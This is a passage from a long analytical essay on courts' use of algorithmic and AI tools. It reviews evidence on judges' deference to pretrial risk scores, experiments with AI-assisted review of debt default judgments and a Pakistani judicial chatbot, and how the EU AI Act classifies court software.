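The Court of Justice of the European Union is less willing to rely on the debtor to object. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (C-618/10, 2012), a bank sought a payment order against a man who had borrowed 30,000 euros for a car. The contract charged 29 percent interest on late payments. A Spanish court struck down that clause on its own initiative, and the bank appealed because Spanish procedure did not allow the court to do so. The EU judges held that a court with the necessary facts and law before it must be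 able to examine whether such a term is unfair, even if the consumer has not objected. They saw a considerable risk that consumers would not object because the deadline was short, a defence cost too much for the sum at stake, or they did not know their rights.

Later rulings closed several ways around this duty. In *Finanmadrid* (C-49/14, 2016), a court official without power to assess the terms had issued the order, and the judge enforcing it could not examine them either. The Court held that EU law does not permit this. Under the Polish procedure in *Profi Credit Polska* (C-176/17, 2018), consumers had two weeks to object and had to pay three quarters of the court fee. The Court found this right to object too burdensome to make up for the missing examination. In *Bondora* (C-453/18, 2019), it allowed courts to ask the creditor for the contract so that they could examine the terms. In *SPV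 Project 1503* (C-693/19, 2022), it required that Italian courts be able to check the terms at the enforcement stage if there was no sign that anyone had done so before.

None of these cases concerned the German procedure, which is easier to defend than the Polish one because objecting is free and easy. But the German computer never receives the contract, and a frightened debtor in Germany may ignore a court letter as readily as one in Spain. It is debatable whether free objections are enough in every consumer case.

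The rulings protect consumers against unfair contract terms, so they do little for an airline that receives a payment order. An airline with a legal department can object in minutes. The German model would not solve the problem in the Lisbon case either, because the passenger has already objected and sent her evidence, and she needs a judge to read it.

### Where the saved time goes

Engel and Weinshall's Israeli experiment gives supporters of court software their best evidence that judges use spare time well. An older study of Israeli courts, Beenstock and Haitovsky's *Does the appointment of judges increase the output of the judiciary?*, had found that each judge completes fewer cases when the courts appoint more judges. Engel and Weinshall's results suggest that this happens because judges spend longer on each case, though the older finding alone could also mean that they work less hard.

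Appointing more judges leaves each judge with fewer files, whereas software only shortens the work on each file. The court can respond by giving each judge more files. For example, a hypothetical judge has 1,500 hours a year for 1,000 files. The 900 routine files take an hour each, and the 100 difficult ones take six. Software that saves 20 minutes on each routine file would save her 300 hours a year.

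| What the court does | Files per year | Hours left for each difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the caseload as it is | 1,000 | 9 |
| Raises it by a quarter | 1,250 | 6 |
| Raises it by half, because routine files now take two thirds of the time | 1,500 | 4 |

In the last row, the court makes the plausible mistake of measuring the time saved on routine files and applying that saving to all files. Difficult cases therefore get a third less time than before, even though the software works as promised.

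In the United States, case targets for judges can have little connection to the time a case needs. Government Executive's *Biden Admin. Suspends Immigration Judge Quotas, Prompting Similar Requests Elsewhere* (2021) reports that the Justice Department introduced a quota of 700 cases a year for immigration judges in 2018 and announced its suspension in 2021. The quota changed with the government rather than in response to new evidence about how long a careful decision takes. Soon after the announcement, disability judges asked for relief from their own requirement to schedule at least 50 cases a month.

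German judges have no annual quota of this kind, because the constitution protects their independence, but they can come under pressure in other ways. In 2012 a court president in Karlsruhe admonished an appeal judge for completing far fewer cases than his colleagues. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2017 that such an admonition is lawful unless it requires more cases than a judge can properly handle. The state ministries also use a system called PEBB§Y, which assigns an average number of minutes to each type of case, to calculate how many judges they need. If software reduces the time judges spend on the average passenger claim, the next survey will probably record fewer minutes, and the ministry can justify fewer posts.

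The first premise, that volume leaves a judge too little time for each case, is therefore credible even without software. Overload changed outcomes in American appeal courts, and a modest reduction in workload apparently changed them in Israel. The size of the effect on German passenger claims is unknown, and it may be smaller where the law fixes the sums and most files are routine. Unless courts commit the hours that software saves to difficult cases, the more likely result is more files or fewer judges, because a ministry can easily count completed cases but has no comparable measure of the attention each one received.

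## How judges respond to algorithmic risk scores

American criminal courts offer the best chance to see whether busy judges defer to a program, because some judges there have had algorithmic advice for decades. The advice is usually a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial. Kentucky has used some such tool since the 1970s, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Research on these courts is the largest body of field evidence on judges and algorithmic advice. The judges decided real cases, and court records show what many of the defendants did afterwards. However, none of these judges was checking a draft ruling, which limits what a German court can learn from them.

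### How the scores work and how well they predict

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the defendant's age and eight details of the criminal record. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a weighted count of these facts produces two scores on a six-point scale, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. The calculation does not use race or gender. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail, and the judge can accept, modify or ignore it.

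*Man and machine*, the 2026 review by Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi, sorts the research by three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and what judges do with its advice. These questions need separate answers, since even a very accurate tool has no effect if judges ignore it.

Pretrial risk tools predict moderately well. Across studies of six tools, a defendant who went on to offend or miss court had a higher score than one who did not in roughly 64 to 73 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A judge with additional information would therefore have good reason to disagree with a score fairly often.

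Studies comparing algorithms with judges have had mixed results. In a 2018 simulation by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, a machine-learning model could have reduced misconduct, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent. In Wisconsin, following the advice of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than judges' own decisions did without it.

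The two reviewers conclude that judges often override the tools and that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They see no evidence of over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation when one would have decided correctly alone. This is the best evidence so far against the critics' third premise, that people checking decisions in a hurry defer to the tool, but it comes from a small number of good studies, almost all of them American.

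### Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 Kentucky law made the risk score mandatory. Release without money bail became the default for defendants with a low or moderate score, and judges had to give a reason for any other decision (Albright 2019, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*). Of the American systems described here, this one is closest to a draft ruling, because the judge starts from a result that somebody has already chosen.

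In the law's first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, summarised in The Intercept (2020). Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised releases among low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 points, compared with the actual rise of 4 points.

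Virginia adopted a risk tool for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but also departed from it in systematic ways. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In the working-paper version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported that judges used the scores less over time.

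In both states the tool's influence shrank, whereas Grabmair expects judges to check proposals less and less. Judges' experience with each kind of tool may explain the difference. A bail judge who detains somebody never finds out whether the person would have returned to court, and so has little chance to see a score proved right, while a judge who works with good drafts sees most days that they are right. If this guess is correct, judges could come to trust drafting software more over time even though they came to use risk scores less.

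### Two randomized trials

Comparing a state before and after a reform can't fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. A team led by the statistician Kosuke Imai therefore ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, the case number determined whether the judge saw the PSA. The judge then chose at a short hearing between cash bail and a signature bond, which *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes as release without a deposit.

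The Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) covered 1,891 cases. According to *Man and machine*, judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but the number of mistakes they made did not differ significantly from that of judges without it. The measured effect may also depend on how a trial distributes the scores among judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* explores this possibility by reallocating the Dane County cases to simulated judges.

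The 70 percent figure overstates deference because it includes every case in which the judge would have reached the same result alone. A similar trial in Utah shows how large the share of such cases can be. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from four counties. Utah is a closer match for German small claims than Wisconsin is, because the judge makes the first bail decision without a hearing. She logs into an online system and reads the charges and the arresting officer's explanation of the arrest, which is a paragraph or two long. She can also search for a criminal record, and in a randomly chosen group of cases she sees the PSA.

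The table shows each combination as a share of all cases in the group. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| PSA recommended release, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA advised against release, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
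| PSA advised against release, judge did not release | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Judge and PSA agreed | 42.3% | 48.3% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation raised judges' agreement with it from 42 to 48 percent of cases. The effect was largest where the PSA recommended release. Judges released 20 percent of those defendants without the advice and 28 percent with it. A German court that reported how often its judges approved drafts would also need to measure how often judges reach the same ruling without seeing a draft, because a judge who signs 95 percent of drafts might have reached the same rulings on her own.

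### What an override proves

Judges in Utah set cash bail for 72 percent of the people whom the PSA recommended for release. Such frequent overrides are hard to reconcile with the claim that judges generally rubber-stamp a program's recommendations.

But a judge can override a recommendation without individual review. For example, a judge who sets bail at $500 for everyone arrested for drug possession overrides every recommendation to release such defendants, regardless of what is in their files. She is as inattentive as a judge who accepts every recommendation, though her override rate makes her look independent.

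To find out whether overrides improve decisions, researchers need to know what a detained person would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses bail cases from one US city, where assignment to judges is nearly random and strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants. The conduct of people whom only a lenient judge would release indicates how a strict judge's detainees would have behaved.

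*Man and machine* reports that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10 percent, about six of the 62 judges in the sample, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Their success doesn't seem to be luck alone, because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or certain violent charges. The weaker judges also used information that the algorithm lacked, but they tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

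The Utah data reflect better on the judges, but they are weaker evidence. When the PSA recommended release and the judge did not see the recommendation, 9.8 percent of the people the judge released were rearrested, compared with 14.0 percent of those given cash bail. The judges may have noticed a risk that the PSA missed. Imai and colleagues caution that such raw rates can't show whether the judges or the PSA were right, because nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved without it.

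Judges' overrides can also differ by the defendant's race. Albright's 2019 research on Kentucky, as summarised by The Intercept, found that judges rejected the lenient recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Requiring judges to give a reason did not prevent this. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a commentary in the Kentucky Law Journal, suggests that the algorithm may be correct and that judges introduce the bias by overriding it.

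In Virginia, judges sentenced young defendants more leniently than the tool advised, and Black defendants more harshly. Young people reoffend more often, which raises their risk scores, but many judges regard youth as a reason for a milder sentence. Such a judge can accept the tool's prediction and still have a good reason to reject its recommendation. The harsher treatment of Black defendants has no comparable justification, but an override rate would not distinguish it from leniency towards the young.

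Judges' own interests also affect whether they follow algorithmic advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards they returned to their usual practice, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. The judges probably followed the advice more often because releasing the wrong person had become riskier for them, rather than because they were reading more carefully.

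### From a risk score to a draft ruling

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review excludes studies of document generation and case classification, the tasks that FRAUKE and OLGA perform. Anyone who cites the review to defend such systems therefore has to show that judges would treat a draft as they treat a score.

Frequent overrides in bail courts are weak evidence that judges would scrutinize draft judgments. If a bail judge never looks at the risk score and decides as she always has, researchers record an override whenever her decision differs from the recommendation. If a judge signs a draft judgment without looking at the file, her court records an approval. The same inattention would therefore produce many overrides in a bail court and almost none in a court that uses drafts. Some of the resistance in Kentucky and Utah may come from the kind of inattention that critics fear in Frankfurt.

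Departing from the advice in a bail case also takes less work than rejecting a draft judgment, which the judge then has to rework. A Utah judge selects a different option on the screen, and a Kentucky judge adds a reason.

The form of the advice also affects judges' decisions. In a later study of Kentucky, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. In *Who decides?*, an account of the research for the Minneapolis Fed, McKay (2025) stresses that decisions changed even where the underlying prediction stayed the same. Judges responded to the recommendation itself, separately from the information the score gave them about the defendant. A draft judgment goes further than a recommendation because it contains both the decision and the reasons for it.

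Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation, because they can point to the official advice if a released defendant commits a crime. This effect should be weaker in passenger claims, since hardly anyone will publicly blame a judge for a wrong ruling over 400 euros. But the low stakes also remove a reason to override the recommendation. An American judge who fears headlines after a bad release may set bail whatever the score, which would help explain why so many rejected lenient advice. A German judge deciding a passenger claim has no such fear and doesn't stand for election.

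The American evidence helps supporters of the software most on the question of time pressure. Bail hearings often last less than five minutes, according to *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want* (Feiner, 2024), an article about the sociologist Sino Esthappan's research on these hearings, published as *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025). Judges still deferred to the software only selectively, which suggests that haste alone does not make them defer.

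Judges may make little use of risk scores because they already have quick ways to decide. *Man and machine* cites a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a two-factor rule best described how three quarters of the judges decided. For passenger claims, a draft ruling would be the quickest way to finish a case, and the main alternative is the judge's own file of old rulings.

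Bail judges also have much more room to disagree than judges deciding passenger claims. Two careful bail judges can reach different answers on the same file because how much risk justifies detaining someone is partly a question of values. In most passenger claims, the distance and the delay determine the sum, so careful judges would rarely need to override a good draft. A low override rate would therefore not by itself be a sign of rubber-stamping.

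Judges with the same override rate can make very different numbers of errors. Suppose two judges each receive the same 1,000 draft judgments in passenger claims, of which 30 are wrong, and each changes 30, an override rate of 3 percent. If one corrects all 30 errors while the other corrects five and makes 25 correct drafts wrong, the second judge signs 50 wrong rulings and the first signs none. A court could tell them apart by having somebody reread a sample of the files. This is easier than judging an override in a bail case, because the evidence on the passenger's delay is still there after the ruling.

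FRAUKE does not recommend a result, so it has no override rate. The closest comparison in the American research is the bail judge who ignores the score and follows her own habit. Kentucky's default is the better comparison for OLGA's case groups and the drafts at Erding. Judges there often rejected the preselected result, but they did not have to write a new judgment each time they did.

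## Experiments with AI recommendations and draft rulings

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) slowly reread debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to learn how many errors the court makes when hurried. They then tested whether AI recommendations would help reviewers catch more of the errors. Most of the team works at Stanford University, and the court's judges and attorneys helped define what counts as an error.

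### What four minutes of review missed

The lawsuits come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lenders and sue to collect. Defendants respond in only 6 percent of the court's debt collection cases, so a default judgment is the usual outcome. When a defendant doesn't respond, a German judge would take the claimant's account as true, but California requires a debt buyer to document several facts, such as who has owned the debt and when the debtor last paid.

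Each year as many as 30,000 of these requests go to court staff for manual review. The staff attorneys check more than a dozen requirements in files that average about 55 pages. The researchers estimate that the attorneys have roughly four minutes per case, based on weekly requests and available attorney hours.

The audit covered 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. Trained law students checked each file against written guidelines, taking 14 minutes on average. Three students checked every case, and the majority answer counted as correct. By this standard:

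- 4 percent of the cases had a defect that should have barred the judgment, such as a suit filed after the four-year time limit.
- 10 percent contained inconsistencies that should have led to a smaller sum.
- 32 percent had flaws that the debt buyer should have corrected first, such as missing evidence for the debtor's last known address.

Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand wrong default judgments in debt cases every year. Four percent of 30,000 is 1,200, but the 4 percent is based on only seven or eight cases, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent. Some of the defendants in these barred judgments probably did owe the money to a company that sued too late or could not prove it owned the debt.

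About half of the sample is especially informative because the researchers chose those cases from requests for default judgment, whether or not the court had granted them. If the staff had been turning away bad requests, some rejections should have appeared here. The court granted all 92, although six had defects that should have barred judgment. (The paper elsewhere gives the size of this group as 96.)

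In six files, a legally relevant difference did not change the ruling. Six cases can't prove that the staff never catch a barring defect. The students also applied requirements as the court understood them in September 2025 to suits filed in 2023 and 2024, so the staff may have followed a different standard on some points. Still, rubber-stamping would produce records like these, and these rulings involved no decision support.

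### Recommendations with quoted evidence

The researchers built a program called the Default Assistant, which is separate from Learned Hand, the drafting tool on trial in Los Angeles. It checks the legal requirements one at a time. It converts the scanned pages into text and retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. Then GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI language model, picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the requirement. The program looks for each quote in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the quoted passages.

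This order protects against invented quotes but not against an overlooked page, because a passage the program never retrieves cannot appear among the quotes.

Sixty-six law students took part in the experiment. They attended an 80-minute training session designed with one of the court's attorneys, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each, and decided whether the case met seven requirements. Both groups had the same files and checklist.

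With the assistant, students' accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to about 94 percent. They also needed 25.9 percent less time, saving almost 13 seconds per requirement. That amounts to about 4.3 minutes instead of 5.8 for all seven requirements. Even with the assistant, students took slightly longer than court staff have for a case, and the staff have more to check.

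The published comparison uses 204 reviews per group, or 408 in total. Sixty-six people reviewing 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The assistant helped most when students had to search many pages for one fact. When they had to find the date of the last payment, errors fell by 47 percent and review time by 34 percent. Errors fell by 5 percent when they only had to compare the sum in the request with the sum in the complaint. This supports the argument that software is most useful when an answer takes a long time to find but little time to verify.

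### Missed defects and false alarms

Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Based on the published rates, the unaided students made about 165 errors and the aided students about 90. Only 22 of the unaided students' errors and 14 of the aided students' errors were missed defects. The rest were objections to papers that were in order. A court that granted every sampled request raised no false alarms in that sample, so the gain in overall accuracy is little evidence that the aid would reduce the court's own mistakes, which are missed defects.

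The table shows how many defects each group caught, calculated from the published rates. The other two requirements had no defects in the files under review.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Request matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
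| Chain of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 |

The share of defects caught rose from 75 to 84 percent with the assistant, but six of the eight additional catches concern a single requirement. Some files went to several students, and Worledge and colleagues warn that the changes for payment dates, addresses and matching requests reflect only one or two cases each. The slight fall for the debtor's address is a difference of one review, too small to show that the assistant made anyone less attentive. The ownership result is more worrying, because a gap in the chain of ownership should bar the judgment and students missed half of these gaps with or without the assistant.

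Overall, the unaided students caught about 8 of 11 barring defects and the aided students about 9. The court had caught none of its six. This comparison is rough because the numbers are very small and the students knew researchers were testing them, but it suggests that a checklist and a few more minutes may improve detection more than the AI does.

### How often the students followed wrong advice

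To measure over-reliance, the researchers counted cases in which the assistant was wrong, an aided student followed it, and an unaided student got the same point right. They found a few such cases for several requirements. But the aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its errors.

The assistant's published accuracy on its own was about 93 percent of the requirements, which implies roughly 104 wrong recommendations across the 204 reviews. If the students caught more than half of these, fewer than 52 of their 90 or so errors came from following the assistant. The other 40 or so must have been correct recommendations that they overrode. The students therefore removed many errors but added nearly as many. Students working with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, but the difference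 was not statistically significant.

The assistant made fewer errors than the unaided students, so by the break-even formula, even a student who accepted all of its output would have been more accurate than the unaided students were on average. Critics therefore can't claim that deference raised the number of errors here, but supporters can't credit human review with much of the improvement either.

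Risk scores seem to differ from the debt cases, where people at least matched the software. *Man and machine* describes a laboratory study in which people who received algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than those without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. One likely reason for the difference is that the file in a debt case contains the payment date, whereas no document shows whether a defendant will return to court.

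### Which way the limits point

It is hard to predict how the results would differ with court staff instead of law students. Staff who have handled hundreds of these cases would probably make fewer errors than students when working alone, so the assistant would have less to improve. They might also be better at spotting wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments on automation bias and finds the bias weaker or absent when professionals did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that found the bias used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the result.

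Judges may be at risk too, even though they are professionals doing their own job. A judge on her fortieth passenger claim of the week is like the crowd workers in that her task is repetitive and she gains by finishing it. The students in Los Angeles, who spent one evening on unfamiliar material, may well have been more alert than either.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, novices relied on the AI too much and experts too little. Experienced court staff might therefore override more correct recommendations than the students did.

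The ten-minute limit probably makes the assistant look less useful than it would be in court. With only four minutes, unaided reviewers would miss more, and the gap between the groups could grow. But aided reviewers would also have less time to open the quoted passages, so the study probably understates over-reliance too. If both groups used every available minute, the time saving would disappear. The researchers used the same limit throughout, so their results can't show how these effects would balance out.

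The checklist helped both groups. By improving the unaided students' performance, it reduced the measured gain from the AI. The court has no standard checklist of this kind. A court that introduced the program and the checklist together might see a larger improvement, but it could not attribute all of it to the AI.

Any requirement that a student had not finished after ten minutes counted as satisfied. The unaided students were slower, so this rule presumably affected them more often. Most requirements were satisfied, so the automatic answer was usually right, which would have inflated their overall accuracy. Where there was a defect, however, the automatic answer counted as a miss, which would exaggerate the assistant's advantage in detecting defects. Both effects are probably small, since students on average finished well within the limit.

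The answer key favours the software in a less obvious way, because the researchers broke each legal requirement into the same smaller questions for the assistant and for the students who produced the correct answers. Nobody could be marked wrong for missing a fact that these questions didn't cover. The experiment therefore tested whether people and software can work through a known list of questions, but the passenger with the photographed text message has a problem that may not be on any list.

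In the fairness test, the researchers replaced defendants' names in 155 files with names that suggest a different race or gender, and the assistant's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. This result is reassuring about the assistant, but this test also left out the people who would review its advice.

Results could improve with long-term use if reviewers learn where the assistant is weak, or worsen if they stop checking its work. The team is planning a year-long study at the court, which should be much more informative about these effects than a single evening.

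### Deliberately wrong advice

The Los Angeles researchers could study only the mistakes the assistant happened to make. Planting errors gives a cleaner measurement because everyone faces the same mistake. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. Some experts saw the score labelled as a person's and others as an AI's. The work was identical, so any difference between the two groups' reviews had to come from the label.

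When the suggested score was too harsh, the experts' final marks were 22 percent further from the correct one if they believed an AI had suggested the score. Reviewers might likewise approve a wrongly harsh draft ruling more often when it comes from a program than when it comes from a clerk. Marking differs from judging, though, since an expert can change a score by a few points without writing new reasons. Still, the effect appeared even among professionals doing a familiar kind of task.

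*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a detection rate for questions from the admission test for American law schools. These questions test reasoning and require no knowledge of law. The AI alone answered 60 percent of them correctly.

| What participants saw | Share of correct final answers |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| The AI's answer and its probabilities | 47.0% |
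| The AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| The AI's answer and an AI-written explanation | 72.5% |

People who saw only the AI's answer did worse than the AI alone, so they must have rejected many correct answers. With AI-written explanations, they did considerably better than the AI, accepting 89.2 percent of its right answers but correcting only 47.5 percent of its wrong ones.

A court should be careful about applying the good result for explanations. A reasoning question contains everything needed to check the answer, in about a paragraph on the screen, whereas the reasons in a draft ruling may depend on page 40 of a file. In the tutoring study, written reasoning made people more willing to accept correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice. Worledge and colleagues cite similar findings and therefore chose quoted evidence, which can send the reader back to the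 file.

The AI in the reasoning test was also wrong 40 percent of the time, which gives people good reason to be suspicious. Someone reviewing a program that errs on 7 percent of points, as the one in Los Angeles does, has less reason to be suspicious and might catch a smaller share of its errors.

### Summaries, highlighting and early help

Software can also help before anyone drafts a ruling, as MAKI is meant to do in Lower Saxony. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of such help with 206 law students who worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting of the important passages cut their time by 30 percent without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work.

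This is probably because a careful reader of a summary still has to read the complaint, while highlighting speeds up that reading. Highlighting also keeps the unmarked text in view, so a judge might still notice an onward flight that a summary had left out. On this evidence, courts developing a tool like MAKI should try highlighting first.

A related worry is that judges who get help early will understand the case less well. The Supreme Court of Canada made a similar point when it said that putting reasons into her own words helps a judge think. A randomized trial at the University of Minnesota gives some evidence against this worry. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that the trial involved about 100 law students and that using AI at the start did not reduce their later understanding of the legal principles. The American Arbitration Association's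 *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, in which one of the researchers, Daniel Schwarcz, discusses the trial, reports that the students who used AI early performed better later, even after losing access to it.

This is encouraging for teaching new judges the law of passenger claims. An experienced judge already knows that law but may not know what is in a particular file, such as a photograph sent in by a passenger, and she will not learn that from a better grasp of legal principles.

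### Pakistani judges with a chatbot

A far larger experiment than the one in Los Angeles involved real judges and real cases. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and draws on about 129,000 court decisions and statutes. It retrieves ten passages for each question and cites them in footnotes. This kind of retrieval seems worthwhile. In Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues' *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), a legal tool that also retrieves its sources did not increase the amount of invented content in users' work.

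The researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 received the chatbot and a course on using it, which included practice in checking its sources. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course. Judges who took the chatbot course used the chatbot far more, sending about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had the chatbot but only the general course.

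Districts where many judges had the chatbot and the specific course later closed more cases than districts where few did. The researchers compared whole districts because official statistics exist only at that level. At the median level of exposure, they estimate 1,848 additional closed cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent.

That is a remarkably large effect. In a median district, only about a fifth of judges had received the chatbot and the specific course. If they alone produced the increase, each closed nearly a third more cases while using about five prompts a week. Each answer may have saved a great deal of time, but participation was voluntary, and districts with many interested judges may have been improving for other reasons. The researchers compared each district with its own past, which controls for stable differences between districts but not for other changes in the same year.

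The quality measures are reassuring but indirect. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases did not rise, and may have fallen slightly. It will take years to see how many of the appealed rulings higher courts reverse. Appeals would reveal little about the quality of small-claims rulings anyway, because hardly anyone appeals them.

The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course. It rated the later opinion better in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and the specific course, against 42 percent in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample, and their combined assessment matched the model's about 71 percent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. The comparisons covered clarity, the presentation of facts and legal reasoning. An opinion can improve on all three and still omit a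 document that should have changed the result, which only a reader with the case file would notice.

The chat records give clearer evidence of how much judges delegated. In nearly 60 percent of prompts, judges asked for information, such as a point of procedure. In about a fifth, they had already decided on the conclusion and wanted text for it, which is close to how FRAUKE works. In another fifth, they asked the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply reasoning or write an order, without giving much input of their own. They did so even though they had to ask each time. With a system that drafts every ruling automatically, as at Erding, judges would receive a proposal in every case in the program without asking.

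### What happens to the draft afterwards

JudgeGPT's chat histories record a judge's request for a draft order and the tool's answer, but not whether the judge then signed the draft unchanged, rewrote part of it or discarded it. Surveys of judges are even less specific. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 22.4 percent of US federal judges in one survey used AI weekly or daily.

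The official accounts of FRAUKE and OLGA include no experiments with users and no figures on how often judges edit or reject what the programs prepare. For OLGA, the court could start by comparing the case group the program assigned with the one the judge finally used. FRAUKE would first need regular users. Until a German court publishes such figures, the results from Los Angeles are the closest available, and they come from students who checked a list of requirements in undefended debt cases.

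Public pressure may not force courts to collect these figures. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, and made the final decision. Among Black liberal participants, it only narrowed. A court could therefore satisfy most of the public by having a judge sign each draft, even if she had not opened the file.

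## Laws and guidelines on human review

The rules for court software require judges to understand the program, check its output and answer for the ruling. But few of these rules require anyone to show that the judge checked the output.

### Which court software is high-risk

Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 8(a) covers AI intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and the law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Recital 61 justifies this by citing the risk of bias, errors and opacity, and adds that AI may support judges but must not replace them.

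Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews the result;
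- prepare an assessment that falls under Annex III.

A provider, roughly the organisation that develops the system, that claims an exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, kept both requirements but reduced the paperwork.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The amendment postponed their start for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that the new date covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections include Article 14 on human oversight and Article 27 on fundamental rights assessments. The official reason for the delay, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus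 on AI*, is that the technical standards and the bodies that certify systems were not ready.

Courts may have even longer for software they already use. Article 111(2) sets a grace period for older systems, and the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply. The grace period could cover OLGA as long as nobody significantly changes its design.

### Three designs under the Act

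The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission has published examples for courts in the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, and several closely resemble the German projects.

A text assembler for passenger claims can run entirely on rules people have written. When the judge ticks "weather" and "dismiss", the program inserts the paragraph about storms. The Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output, and recital 12 excludes programs that only execute rules defined by humans. The Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte conclude that simple if-then systems, of which FRIDA is one, fall outside the Act. Whether a program counts as an AI system depends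 on the technique it uses, whatever task it performs.

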